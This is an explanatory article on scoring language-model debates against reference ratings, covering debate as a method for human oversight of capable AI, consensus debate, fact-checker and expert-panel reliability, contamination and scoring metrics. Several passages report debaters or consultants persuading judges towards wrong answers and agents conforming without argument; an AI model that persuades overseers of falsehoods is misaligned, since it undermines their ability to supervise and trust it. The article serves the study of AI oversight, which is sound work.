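# Checking the Outcomes of Language-Model Debates Against Reference Ratings, and What Counts as Ground Truth for Value Questions

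## Debates between language models and how their outcomes are read

In a language-model debate, two or more large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, exchange arguments about a question before anyone settles on an answer. Some researchers use these debates to help a person, or a weaker model, supervise a model that knows more than they do. Others use them to get better answers from the models. In both cases, someone has to check whether the debate's result is right, usually by comparing it with a *reference rating*, the rating that experts, fact-checkers or a sample of the public gave to the same question.

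Checking a debate's outcome is easy in arithmetic, because nobody doubts that the answer key records the correct answer, or *ground truth*. It is harder for a *contested statement*, on which informed people disagree. It is harder still for a *value-laden question*, because philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers at all. The answer to a value-laden question depends at least partly on what is good, right or worth more.

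### Judged debate

In a *judged debate*, two models argue opposite sides and a third party, human or model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, OpenAI, 2018) proposed the idea. In its version, both agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent's only goal is to win. The original rules let both agents defend the same answer, but later experiments have mostly assigned them opposite ones.

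The running example in "AI Safety via Debate" is the question of where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped reading there would probably choose Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly and the losing agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It follows one line of objection and reply instead of listing all the advantages of Alaska and Bali. The hope is that the judge can learn something about the whole tree of arguments, without seeing it, from a line chosen by two strong opponents.

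The bet has a mathematical counterpart in which the human judge is replaced by H, a quick checking procedure that returns yes or no. A single agent who offers an answer x to a question q can then solve problems of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is yes". If an opponent may reply with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is yes", so the answer has to survive every possible objection. With enough alternating turns, perfect play solves any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and the judge still only does a quick check. Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy, since people are not checking procedures and trained models do not play perfectly.

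The purpose of debate was to help people supervise very capable AI systems. People who can't tell directly whether such a system's answer is good may still be able to tell which of two such systems has the better argument. Language models in 2018 were too weak to test this in words, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the dishonest agent committed in advance to one false digit, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games.

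The case for trusting debate outcomes rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda published later in 2018, asks whether the claim holds outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements".

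### Consensus debate

In a *consensus debate*, several models exchange answers and reasons over multiple rounds, and some rule merges their final answers into one. No model is assigned a side, and there is no judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) introduced this form.

One of their exchanges concerns a school arithmetic problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the task is to find the total number of gems. Each copy of the model first answers alone, then sees the other copies' answers and working and is asked to answer again, taking them into account. The copies settle on 595, which is correct (175 + 140 + 280). If a copy had doubled the diamonds instead of the rubies, it would have got 665, and seeing another copy's working could have helped it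 find the mistake.

Du and colleagues used debates between language models to improve mathematical and strategic reasoning and to reduce false statements of fact. But the procedure does not ensure that the models agree on the right answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the debates sometimes converge on a wrong one.

The outcome of a debate depends partly on the rule used to merge the agents' answers. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) changed only that rule. Under their consensus rules, the agents talk until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them accept one solution. Under their voting rules, the agents talk for a while and then vote on the proposed solutions. With a small Llama 3 model, the voting rules averaged 54.8% on a set of murder mysteries and the consensus rules 28.4%. On a demanding knowledge test the order reversed, with 36.0%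 for consensus and 31.1% for voting.

### What a debate delivers

The *outcome* of a debate is whatever it delivers for scoring, and it comes in three shapes.

The simplest debate outcome is a verdict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges call claims about COVID-19 true or false. Other verdicts have more than two options. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models discuss everyday moral dilemmas and choose among five: the person telling the story is at fault, that person is not at fault, everyone is at fault, nobody is at fault, or there is too little information to say. Some of those debates end in deadlock, and the evaluator must then decide whether to treat "no agreement" as a result or a missing value.

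A second kind of outcome is a rating on a five-point agreement scale, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree". It suits statements that "true" and "false" don't seem to fit, and it is easy to compare with opinion surveys, which often use the same scale. Other five-point scales measure confidence. The judge in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) picks one of two answers and then reports its confidence from 1, a random guess, to 5, absolute certainty. A 3 on that scale means a moderately sure choice, while a 3 on an agreement scale can mean indifference, ignorance or "it depends".

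The third form an outcome can take is a probability, such as 0.85 that the statement is true. A probability gives more information than a verdict, because 0.55 and 0.95 both round to "true". Evaluators often have to derive it from other answers. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges gave a true-or-false answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. "True" at 80 converts naturally to 0.80, but converting "true" at 30 to 0.30 would mean that the claim is probably false, when the judge more likely meant "true, though I'm hardly sure". Evaluators therefore have to choose a conversion before scoring.

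### Three statements, and why people disagree about them

Three statements will serve as test cases:

- "Homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks" (factual).
- "Raising the minimum wage would do more good than harm" (mixed).
- "It is wrong to eat meat" (evaluative).

The mask statement adapts a claim that Rahman and colleagues use as an example, and the evidence on it is mixed. A review, *Conservation Practices for Personal Protective Equipment*, found cloth masks generally less effective than surgical ones against aerosols, the fine droplets that hang in the air, and cites an experiment in which they were half as effective. But measurements on infected people in *Infectious Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) in Exhaled Aerosols* showed no significant difference between surgical masks and the others that participants wore. The study had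 only 69 paired samples from 46 people, and it estimated that wearing any mask reduced fine aerosols by 48%, with a confidence interval from 3% to 72%. Estimates this imprecise could easily hide a real difference between mask types. This is *disagreement over evidence*, and better measurements would narrow it.

Part of the trouble is the statement's imprecise wording. *A comparison of performance metrics for cloth face masks* reports that 15 reusable cloth masks blocked between 17% and 71% of the aerosol from a simulated cough, so "cloth masks" covers masks that perform very differently. *Evidence Review and Practice Recommendation on the Material, Design, and Maintenance* describes a homemade mask, made of four layers of kitchen paper and one of cloth, that stopped 95.15% of an avian influenza virus, against 97.14% for a medical mask. It is unclear whether this counts as a homemade cloth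 mask. Even if it does, the two-point difference is enough to make the statement true, because the statement doesn't specify how many "fewer" means. Two people with identical data could rate the statement differently because of its wording alone. A more exact sentence would end this *disagreement over wording*.

The minimum-wage statement has both problems and a third. People disagree about how many jobs a rise would eliminate, how much it would lift pay and how much of the expense employers would pass on in prices. The statement also omits the size of the rise, the place and the period, so "raising" could mean a 3% increase or a doubling. Even if it specified these details and two economists accepted the same forecast, they could still have a *disagreement over values*. One may think that higher pay for many workers outweighs unemployment for a few, and the other may not.

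Whether eating meat is wrong depends mostly on values. It also depends on facts, such as what farmed animals can feel and whether one person's purchases change how many animals farmers raise, and on wording, such as whether "wrong" means forbidden or merely worse than the alternative and whether "meat" includes steak grown from cells. But two people could agree on all of these points while one believes an animal's interest in staying alive counts for nearly as much as a person's and the other believes it counts for very little. It is hard to say what further measurement would settle that disagreement.

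This matters for scoring because a single rating doesn't separate the sources. A person who marks the minimum-wage statement "disagree" may be pessimistic about jobs, may be imagining a very large rise, or may give great weight to the workers who lose out. When a debate ends at "agree" and the reference rating is "disagree", we can't tell from the gap alone which of these produced it.

### Outcome, process and persuasion

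An evaluator can score three things about a debate, and researchers don't always keep them apart.

Evaluators score a debate's outcome by comparing the final answer with a reference. To measure what the debate contributed, they also need a *pre-debate baseline*, the answers that the same models or judges gave before the debate. If a judge was already right and stayed right, the correct final answer doesn't show that the debate helped.

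Scoring the process means looking at what happened along the way. In a consensus debate this often starts with agreement, and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a clean way to separate agreeing from being right. Take only the questions on which the agents disagreed at first. The *consensus rate* is the share of those on which they end up unanimous:

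consensus rate = (questions that begin in disagreement and end unanimous) / (questions that begin in disagreement)

The *consensus correctness rate* is the share of newly unanimous answers that are correct. Suppose agents start divided on 80 questions, reach unanimity on 60 and are right about 30 of those. The consensus rate is 75%, but the consensus correctness rate is only 50%.

Agents can also reach high agreement without being told to agree, as in *The Social Laboratory* (2025), where agents built on a small Llama model held 362 debates under a neutral moderator. After three rounds, their final positions scored 0.880 on average on a measure of similarity in meaning. Agents also sometimes change their answers without hearing an argument. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examines 5,200 answers that copies of GPT-4o gave to questions on which the copies disagreed. Only 3,277 of them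 were stable when the agent reconsidered by itself. More than a third were therefore liable to change without input from another agent, so an evaluator who attributed every switch to the debate would overcount the changes it caused.

Process also covers *argument quality*, which is how well an argument supports its conclusion, whether or not it persuades anyone. A small part of this can be checked mechanically. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave their debaters a tool that checks each quotation against the source text and marks it as verified or unverified.

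*Persuasiveness* is how much or how often an argument moves its audience towards the side it defends. Khan and colleagues measure it by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, they have the two debaters swap sides and average each debater's win rates. They count a debater as more persuasive than its opponent if its average exceeds one half. Unlike the judge's accuracy, this average can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

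The central claim of 2018 was in effect a prediction that if lies are easy to refute, the winning side will usually be the true one. Testing this prediction requires questions with known answers, and experimenters have mostly picked such questions. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, said in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the tests had clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions are grey or need a lot of nuance.

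The researchers who proposed debate anticipated that value questions would be difficult. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, lists debates over value-laden questions among the things still to test. In the paper, Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They also ask whether people can be argued out of "initially wrong moral sentiments". Testing this would require first deciding which sentiments are wrong.

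A score against a reference is therefore only as informative as the reference. Using agreement among model judges instead does not solve this problem. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) reports that leading models often agreed strongly when they graded debates, partly because related models grade alike, but accuracy estimates based on that agreement did not reliably match the official scores. For the mask statement, the natural reference is a fact-checker's label, which depends on the quality of the underlying studies and on what the checker counts as a cloth mask. For the minimum wage, it might be ratings from a panel of economists, which mix forecasts with priorities. For meat, it would probably be a survey. If most respondents reject the statement and a debate ends by endorsing it, the score will count this as an error, even though the result shows only that the models' conclusion differs from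 majority opinion.

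## Where reference ratings come from and how far they can be trusted

Reference ratings can be unreliable or invalid. *Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. *Validity* is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture, which for a factual statement is whether it is true. Raters can all agree on a wrong answer, just as a bathroom scale that always adds three kilos is reliable but not valid. Reliability is much easier to measure because it only takes a second rater, and most of the research is about it.

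### Labels taken from scientific papers

Researchers can label some statements using the published literature. Usually the person who builds the test set marks each claim true or false or records a number. The label's authority comes from the measurements in the papers. Claims about COVID-19 and the climate suit this method because both subjects have large literatures.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) uses an unusually clean set of this kind. A program computes the answers to its 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from 45,441 records of devices in the research literature. A question might ask for the median efficiency of a group of cells, and an answer counts as correct if it falls within 5% of the computed value. Anyone who reruns the query gets the same answer key, so the key is perfectly reliable.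 Its validity still depends on the records, because an omitted paper or a miscopied figure would produce the same wrong answer on every run.

Few contested statements can be checked with a database query. Before labeling the statement about cloth and surgical masks, for example, someone has to decide which studies to count and what its loose wording means.

Experts don't always agree with reference answers. On one task in *EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark that tests economic reasoning, three economists matched the reference answers 23.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for closed-source language models. The same economists had earlier helped to validate the dataset. Each answered only ten questions on that task, so their score represents 7 matches out of 30 and is weak evidence. The questions may be hard, or the reference answers may differ from what most economists would consider correct.

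### Fact-checkers' verdicts

Fact-checkers, many of them journalists, research public claims and publish a verdict with their reasons. PolitiFact's six-step scale runs from "true" through "half true" and "false" to "pants on fire", which is for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. The Washington Post's Fact Checker gives one to four Pinocchios. The verdicts get their authority from the checkers' experience and published reasoning, since no fixed procedure produces them. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, called assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method".

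The obvious test of reliability is how often two fact-checkers agree about the same claim. But a raw percentage flatters them, because two people who guessed would also agree sometimes. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters, A and B, each sort the same 100 claims into true and false:

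| | B: true | B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: true | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: false | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Two raters each label 100 claims, marking 30 "true" and 70 "false", and they agree on 80. If each had assigned those labels at random, both would say "true" about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say "false" about 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree about 58% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these raters are about halfway between the two.

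Kappa can fall sharply when most claims get the same label. If each rater calls only 10 of the 100 claims true, and their choices overlap on 2, they agree on 84 claims, more than before. But chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa falls to 0.11.

Chloe Lim, a political scientist, compared PolitiFact with the Post's Fact Checker. The abstract of her working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a kappa of 0.52 and describes this as much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. An archived Wikipedia article, *Fact checking*, cites a much more favorable figure from her work. The two outlets gave the same rating to 49 of the 77 statements both had checked and a close rating to 22, so they agreed on 92% if near misses count and 64% if they don't. The published version, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018),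 reports that the outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths. They agreed much less on claims in the "half true" and "mostly false" range, where most contested statements belong.

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, attribute most such disagreements to differences in rating scales and wording. They found 749 claims on Snopes, another fact-checking site, that had a counterpart at PolitiFact, and the two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of them. The researchers read the other 228 and attributed 98 to the different rating systems, 59 to a difference in focus and 57 to claims that looked alike but differed in a key detail. A few came from checking at different times, and only one was a real contradiction. In one of the other cases, Snopes rated the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022 as "false".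 PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up, though neither site thought that salaries had risen.

This is reassuring about the fact-checkers, but less so for anyone who uses their labels to score a debate, because a scoring program compares "false" with "mostly false" without using the article that explains the difference.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, found the same mixture in checks of Donald Trump's statements as president. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the Post's database of false and misleading claims. But across 109 statements that both outlets rated, the Post's Pinocchios and PolitiFact's ratings correlated at only 0.45. "Half true" statements received Pinocchios almost at random. This figure probably understates the agreement somewhat,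 because the sample contained only statements that both outlets considered at least partly false, and a narrow range of ratings tends to lower a correlation.

Differences in wording and scale can't explain all the disagreement between fact-checkers. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three experienced fact-checkers to research the same 207 news articles and rate them on the same scales. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure for more than two raters, was 0.38. The researchers had discussed the larger disagreements from a trial batch with the fact-checkers and concluded that these were reasoned rather than careless. They warn against treating a single fact-checker's ratings as ground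 truth.

### Panels of experts

Fact-checkers avoid forecasts and policy judgements, so the statement about raising the minimum wage needs another kind of rater. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business put together a panel of economists who rate such statements. This panel, the Clark Center for Global Markets' *US Economic Experts Panel*, and its European counterpart together have more than 80 members.

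Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, describe how the American panel works. The seven top economics departments have equal numbers of seats, and the members include men and women of different generations and political leanings. Each member answers on a five-point agreement scale, with "uncertain" in the middle, or declines to give an opinion. Members then rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. They draw on what they know of the research, and the ratings get their authority from the members' standing in the profession.

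One Clark Center for Global Markets poll included two statements about raising the federal minimum wage to $9 an hour. The first was a forecast that the rise would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find work. The second was a judgement that the costs would be small enough compared with the benefits to make the rise a desirable policy.

| Share of answers (%) | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Uncertain | Agree | Strongly agree |
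|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder to find work | 0 | 32 | 24 | 34 | 0 |
| Harder to find work, weighted by confidence | 0 | 38 | 22 | 40 | 0 |
| Desirable policy | 3 | 8 | 32 | 42 | 5 |
| Desirable policy, weighted by confidence | 6 | 10 | 23 | 52 | 10 |

The unweighted rows fall short of 100 because some members gave no answer or no opinion. The panel split almost evenly on the forecast but favoured the policy by 47% to 11%. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago said of the policy statement that it "depends what your social welfare function looks like", meaning how one weighs benefits to some people against losses to others. Economists' knowledge of labour markets gives them authority over the forecast but not obviously over this weighing, and whether anyone is an expert on values is in dispute.

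Weighting by confidence makes the panel look more decided. Among members who gave an opinion on the policy, about 52% agreed, but the weighted share is 62%, largely because uncertain members reported low confidence. Weighting makes sense if confidence reflects knowledge. Gordon and Dahl found that it partly does, since members were more confident in their own field and on questions with a large literature. But confidence also reflects temperament or training. A doctorate from Chicago was associated with 1.5 points more confidence than one from Berkeley, compared with only 0.7 points for expertise in the relevant field.

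Wording adds noise here too. A later Clark Center poll included the statement that a $15 federal minimum wage "would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states". According to Econlife (2021), an economics blog, the roughly 40 responses were split mostly between "agree" and "uncertain". Abhijit Banerjee of MIT asked whether the answer would be yes or no if wages doubled and employment fell by 1%. David Cutler of Harvard had trouble with the word "many". When the Clark Center put the same statement to its European panel, Carol Propper of Imperial College London wrote that she didn't know enough about wage levels and employment patterns to answer. An "uncertain" can therefore mean that the evidence is mixed, that the sentence is vague or that the economist hasn't studied the matter. Since September 2022 the panel has used only two words to describe the size of effects. "Substantial"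 means large enough to make a difference that matters for the behaviour involved, and "measurable" means that the direction is clear even if experts might dispute the size.

### Averages of lay ratings

Reference ratings can also come from averaging the answers of many ordinary people. Each person may know very little, but the average can still be reliable because errors in different directions cancel out. Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans online and showed each one the headline and opening of 20 of the 207 articles that the fact-checkers had researched. The participants answered seven questions about each article's accuracy. The researchers then formed small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and compared each group's average with the average of the three fact-checkers.

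The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. When laypeople could see who had published each article, ratings from groups of 8 correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and ratings from groups of 22 correlated with it at 0.66. The difference between 0.58 and 0.62 was not statistically significant. The laypeople had read a few lines, while the fact-checkers had spent up to half an hour on an article.

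This comparison slightly favors the crowd. The 0.62 is a correlation between single fact-checkers, while the 0.66 is the crowd's correlation with the average of three, which is easier to predict because it contains less noise. If the three fact-checkers' ratings vary by about the same amount, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to roughly 0.57 with any one of them. On a like-for-like basis, then, 22 laypeople predicted a fact-checker's ratings slightly less well than another fact-checker did, which is still impressive given that the laypeople did no research.

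The crowd's average ratings were also less informative for articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed. Allen and colleagues calculated how often a crowd would rate a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen untrue one. The figure was 90% to 92% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% to 78% for the others.

Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most people share, and a larger crowd only reproduces the mistake more precisely. For "It is wrong to eat meat", it isn't clear what would make an answer mistaken. The average also wouldn't show whether people cluster in the middle or split into two camps, but the full distribution of answers would.

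### The ceiling on the score

Unreliable references limit how well any debate can score. Statisticians express the limit like this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the debate outcomes × reliability of the reference)

The true correlation is the one that would remain if both sets of ratings were free of random error. Suppose it is 1, and the debates give the same rating every time, so their reliability is also 1. If the reference has a reliability of 0.64, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed √0.64, or 0.80. If rerunning the debates changes some ratings, so that their reliability is 0.81, that maximum drops to √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72. An evaluator who saw 0.72 might look for flaws in the arguments even though random error explained the entire difference from 1.

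The correlation between two equally skilled raters estimates the reliability of one rating. In the study by Allen and colleagues, the fact-checkers' ratings of political articles correlated at 0.56. The highest correlation a debate system could be expected to reach with a single fact-checker is therefore about 0.75, the square root of 0.56.

Averaging ratings from more people raises the ceiling. If single ratings correlate at r, the average of k of them has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For three fact-checkers whose ratings correlate at 0.56, the reliability is 0.79, and the ceiling, which is its square root, rises to 0.89. Adding two raters can therefore raise the best attainable score by more than many improvements to a debate would.

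The same formula can estimate the true correlation from an observed one. Allen and colleagues had four professional journalists rate the same 207 articles. The journalists' ratings correlated with one another at 0.67, and their average correlated at 0.81 with the average of the three fact-checkers' ratings. The two averages have reliabilities of about 0.89 and 0.83, so the ceiling on their correlation is 0.86, and dividing 0.81 by 0.86 gives a true correlation of about 0.94. The two groups were measuring almost the same thing, which may have been accuracy or a way of judging news that people in their trade share. The formula can't distinguish these, because it assumes that errors are random. If debaters and fact-checkers share a mistake, it raises the observed correlation and makes the debates seem more accurate than they are.

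### Old labels, chosen statements and remembered answers

Labels go out of date. The evidence on masks grew during the pandemic, so a verdict from its first months may not match a later one. Economists' ratings also depend on the date. When David Autor of MIT answered the $15 minimum wage question, he wrote that he was "extra nervous" about such a rise during the pandemic. An earlier Clark Center statement concerned a gradual rise to $15 by 2020, and Chicago Booth reported that nearly 40% of the panel were uncertain about its effect on jobs. The deadline passed with the federal minimum still at $7.25, so nobody can check the forecasts against what happened. A model that considers the same statement now has to reason about different prices and wages. Editors may also gradually shift their standards without new evidence, as Poynter noted. An evaluator should at least record when each label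 was written and tell the debaters which date to assume.

Fact-checkers also choose what to check. PolitiFact looks for statements that are verifiable, significant, likely to spread and apt to sound wrong, and it doesn't rate opinions. Lee and colleagues found that only 10.95% of its verdicts were "true" or "mostly true", against 28.65% at Snopes. A system that sorted PolitiFact's claims into "mostly true or better" and "everything else" could therefore score 89% by always answering "everything else". A debate system that scored 85% on these claims would look good but do worse than that. Snopes and PolitiFact overlap on only about 6.5% of their claims, so most labels have no second rating to compare them with, and nobody knows how reliable those particular labels are.

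Debaters may also have seen the labels in training, since fact-checks and the economists' votes are public and models learn from large amounts of public text. In April 2015 a GitHub user posted *Data from scraping the IGM Economic Experts Panel website on 4/8/2015* (elidourado, 2015), a file that lists statements with each economist's name, vote, confidence and comment. (IGM was the panel's earlier name.) A model trained on this file could produce the panel's answer from memory. This problem, called *training-data contamination*, makes a remembered answer look like the result of good reasoning.

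A pre-debate baseline reveals some of the memorization, because agents that have memorized a published rating will often give it before the debate starts. It misses cases where one agent has memorized the rating and the others adopt it during the discussion. The safest remedy is to use statements that people rated after the models' training data ends. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) follows this logic by testing a model out of sample against a household survey. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) cites work on another approach, which trains models on text from known periods so that researchers can be sure what the training text could have contained.

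To save money, a researcher may let a model write the reference or decide which labels to keep. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked models from four open families how confident they were in their answers, and the models reported the highest confidence when they were making things up. When a correct answer was compared with a fabricated one, the correct answer had the higher confidence only 28% to 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if confidence were uninformative. A researcher who kept only the labels that such a model was sure of could therefore end up with a larger share of fabrications. The newest commercial models may behave differently, but this should be checked before their confidence is used as a filter. Debaters that share a model's mistakes also tend to score better against a reference written by that model.

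### Experts who are wrong together

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they share the same blind spots. Gordon and Dahl examined 80 of the economists' questions and found that only 6% of responses went against the consensus, not counting answers of "uncertain". Under a stricter definition, 30% of responses differed from the most common answer. The economists disagreed least on questions with a large academic literature, and Gordon and Dahl found no sign that they split into liberal and conservative camps.

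They interpret this as economists following the evidence, and the link with the size of the literature supports that interpretation. But economists who had all learned the same mistake from the same literature would produce the same pattern. The panel's members also come from a few elite departments, so an assumption common there wouldn't show up as disagreement. Adding similar members would raise the panel's reliability but wouldn't correct a shared mistake.

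A reference can be wrong about many statements and still show which of two debate systems is better. Suppose the questions are true-or-false and the reference is wrong at a rate e, regardless of which system is being scored and whether that system is right. A system with true accuracy a then agrees with the reference at a rate of e + a(1 − 2e). With e = 0.1, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 66%. The gap narrows from 10 points to 8, but the better system stays ahead as long as the reference is right more than half the time.

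Han and colleagues tested something close to this by having Claude Opus 5.5 grade answers from six question-answering systems, first with the computed answer key and then without it. With the key, its verdicts agreed with the truth at a kappa of 0.98, and it ranked all six systems correctly. Without the key, kappa fell to 0.56, but the ranking was still roughly right, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 is a perfect order). Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, had kappas of about 0.1 without the key. Both gave the top rank to the worst system, which answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time.

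So a mediocre reference can be good enough for ranking, but only if its mistakes don't favour one system. Claude's mistakes favoured a system that queried the database directly. Without the key, Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that searched the text of papers. This did little harm to the ranking because the database system was the best, at 52.6% correct against 19.6% for the runner-up. If Claude had been that lenient towards the runner-up, and as strict with the database system as it was with the text-search systems, the runner-up would have scored higher, at about 51% to 42%. A panel of economists could distort a comparison of debate systems in the same way if one system had picked up the profession's habits of thought and the other hadn't.

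## Measuring how closely an outcome matches the reference

### From several answers to one outcome

Comparing a consensus debate with a reference rating requires combining the agents' final answers into one outcome, and the method used can change the error even when the discussion is the same. Suppose three agents finish discussing the minimum-wage statement with ratings of 5, 5 and 2 on the agreement scale, and the reference rating is 4. The mean of their ratings is 4, so the error is zero. The majority answer is 5, which is one point off. A moderator, an extra model that reads the transcript and sets the rating itself, might choose 2, which is two points off.

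The mean suits ratings and probabilities, but it can produce an answer that no agent gave. If two agents end at 1 and two at 5, the mean is 3, which looks like indifference. A majority vote always returns an answer that some agent gave, but it doesn't reflect how far the minority was from that answer. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes researchers who average numerical scores and take the majority for everything else. It also describes weighting votes by each agent's stated confidence, which worked slightly better once the researchers had corrected the confidence figures for miscalibration.

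Few debate designs average the agents' answers. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found 97 debate designs with a definite rule for reaching the final answer. Of these, 46.4% used a majority vote, 20.6% had the agents talk until they all agreed, and only 4.1% took an average. An evaluator who wants a rating on a five-point scale therefore has little precedent to follow.

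When a moderator decides the outcome, the debaters may not give any scores to average. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), two models argue about an essay's grade, but neither is allowed to name a final score. A third model, the moderator, reads the exchange and sets the grade. A wrong grade could come from poor arguments or from a moderator that misjudged good ones. Having the moderator first grade the essay without the transcript would help separate the two.

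Judged debates face the same choice if they use a panel of judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They gave some judges a true background belief and others a false one, in nearly equal numbers, so accuracy started near 50%. After the debates, accuracy was 55.3% with confidence-weighted voting and 53.8% with simple voting. Panels that discussed the case without having to agree ended at 50.0%, and panels that had to agree ended at 44.0%. Most of the loss in accuracy from forced agreement occurred in panels where most judges held the true belief, which fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

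The rule can also change the debate itself. In the comparison by Kaesberg and colleagues, agents under voting rules could vote only after the third round and took 3.38 rounds on average to decide, while agents under consensus rules took 1.42. The amount of discussion may therefore explain some of the gap between the two families of rules. It probably isn't the main cause, because when the researchers varied only the number of rounds before the vote, extra rounds slightly lowered accuracy.

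### Error, order and confidence

Once each statement has a single outcome o and a reference r, an evaluator needs a measure of how close they are over all n statements. The simplest is accuracy:

accuracy = (outcomes equal to the reference) / n

Accuracy counts a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong when the reference is 5. It also depends on the mix of labels, so always giving the most common answer could score 89% on PolitiFact's claims. The same strategy would score 50% on *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the accuracies for each label.

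On a rating scale, the distance matters too. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance in scale points:

mean absolute error = Σ|o − r| / n

This measure leaves out the direction of the errors, so it can't show whether a system rates everything too low. It also treats all steps on the scale as equal, though moving from "uncertain" to "agree" may matter more than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree".

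*Root mean squared error* squares the distances first, which gives large errors more weight:

root mean squared error = √(Σ(o − r)² / n)

Suppose one system's ratings are off by one point on four statements out of five, while another system gets four exactly right and is off by three points on the fifth. The first system has the larger mean absolute error (0.8 against 0.6), but the second has the larger root mean squared error (1.34 against 0.89). Which system is better depends on how much harm one large error would do. Neither measure shows whether a system's ratings are too high or too low.

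*Spearman correlation* compares the order of the statements. The evaluator replaces each rating with its rank, giving tied ratings the average of the ranks they occupy, and correlates the two sets of ranks, a and b:

Spearman correlation = Σ(a − mean a)(b − mean b) / √(Σ(a − mean a)² × Σ(b − mean b)²)

A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed. The correlation ignores the level of the ratings, so a system that rated every statement one point too low could still score 1, even if this changed several ratings from "agree" to "uncertain". Noise in the reference ratings also limits how high the correlation can be.

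For probabilities, the usual measure is the *Brier score*. Here p is the probability that the debate gives to a claim, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = Σ(p − y)² / n

Lower scores are better. Giving a false claim a probability of 0.95 scores 0.90, while giving it 0.55 scores only 0.30. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25, a useful benchmark for the study by Rahman and colleagues. Their human judges scored 0.272 before the debates, slightly worse than the benchmark, and 0.231 afterwards. In *consultancy*, a comparison condition in which one model argues to a judge for an assigned answer, the score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 because the consultants made the judges more confident but no more accurate.

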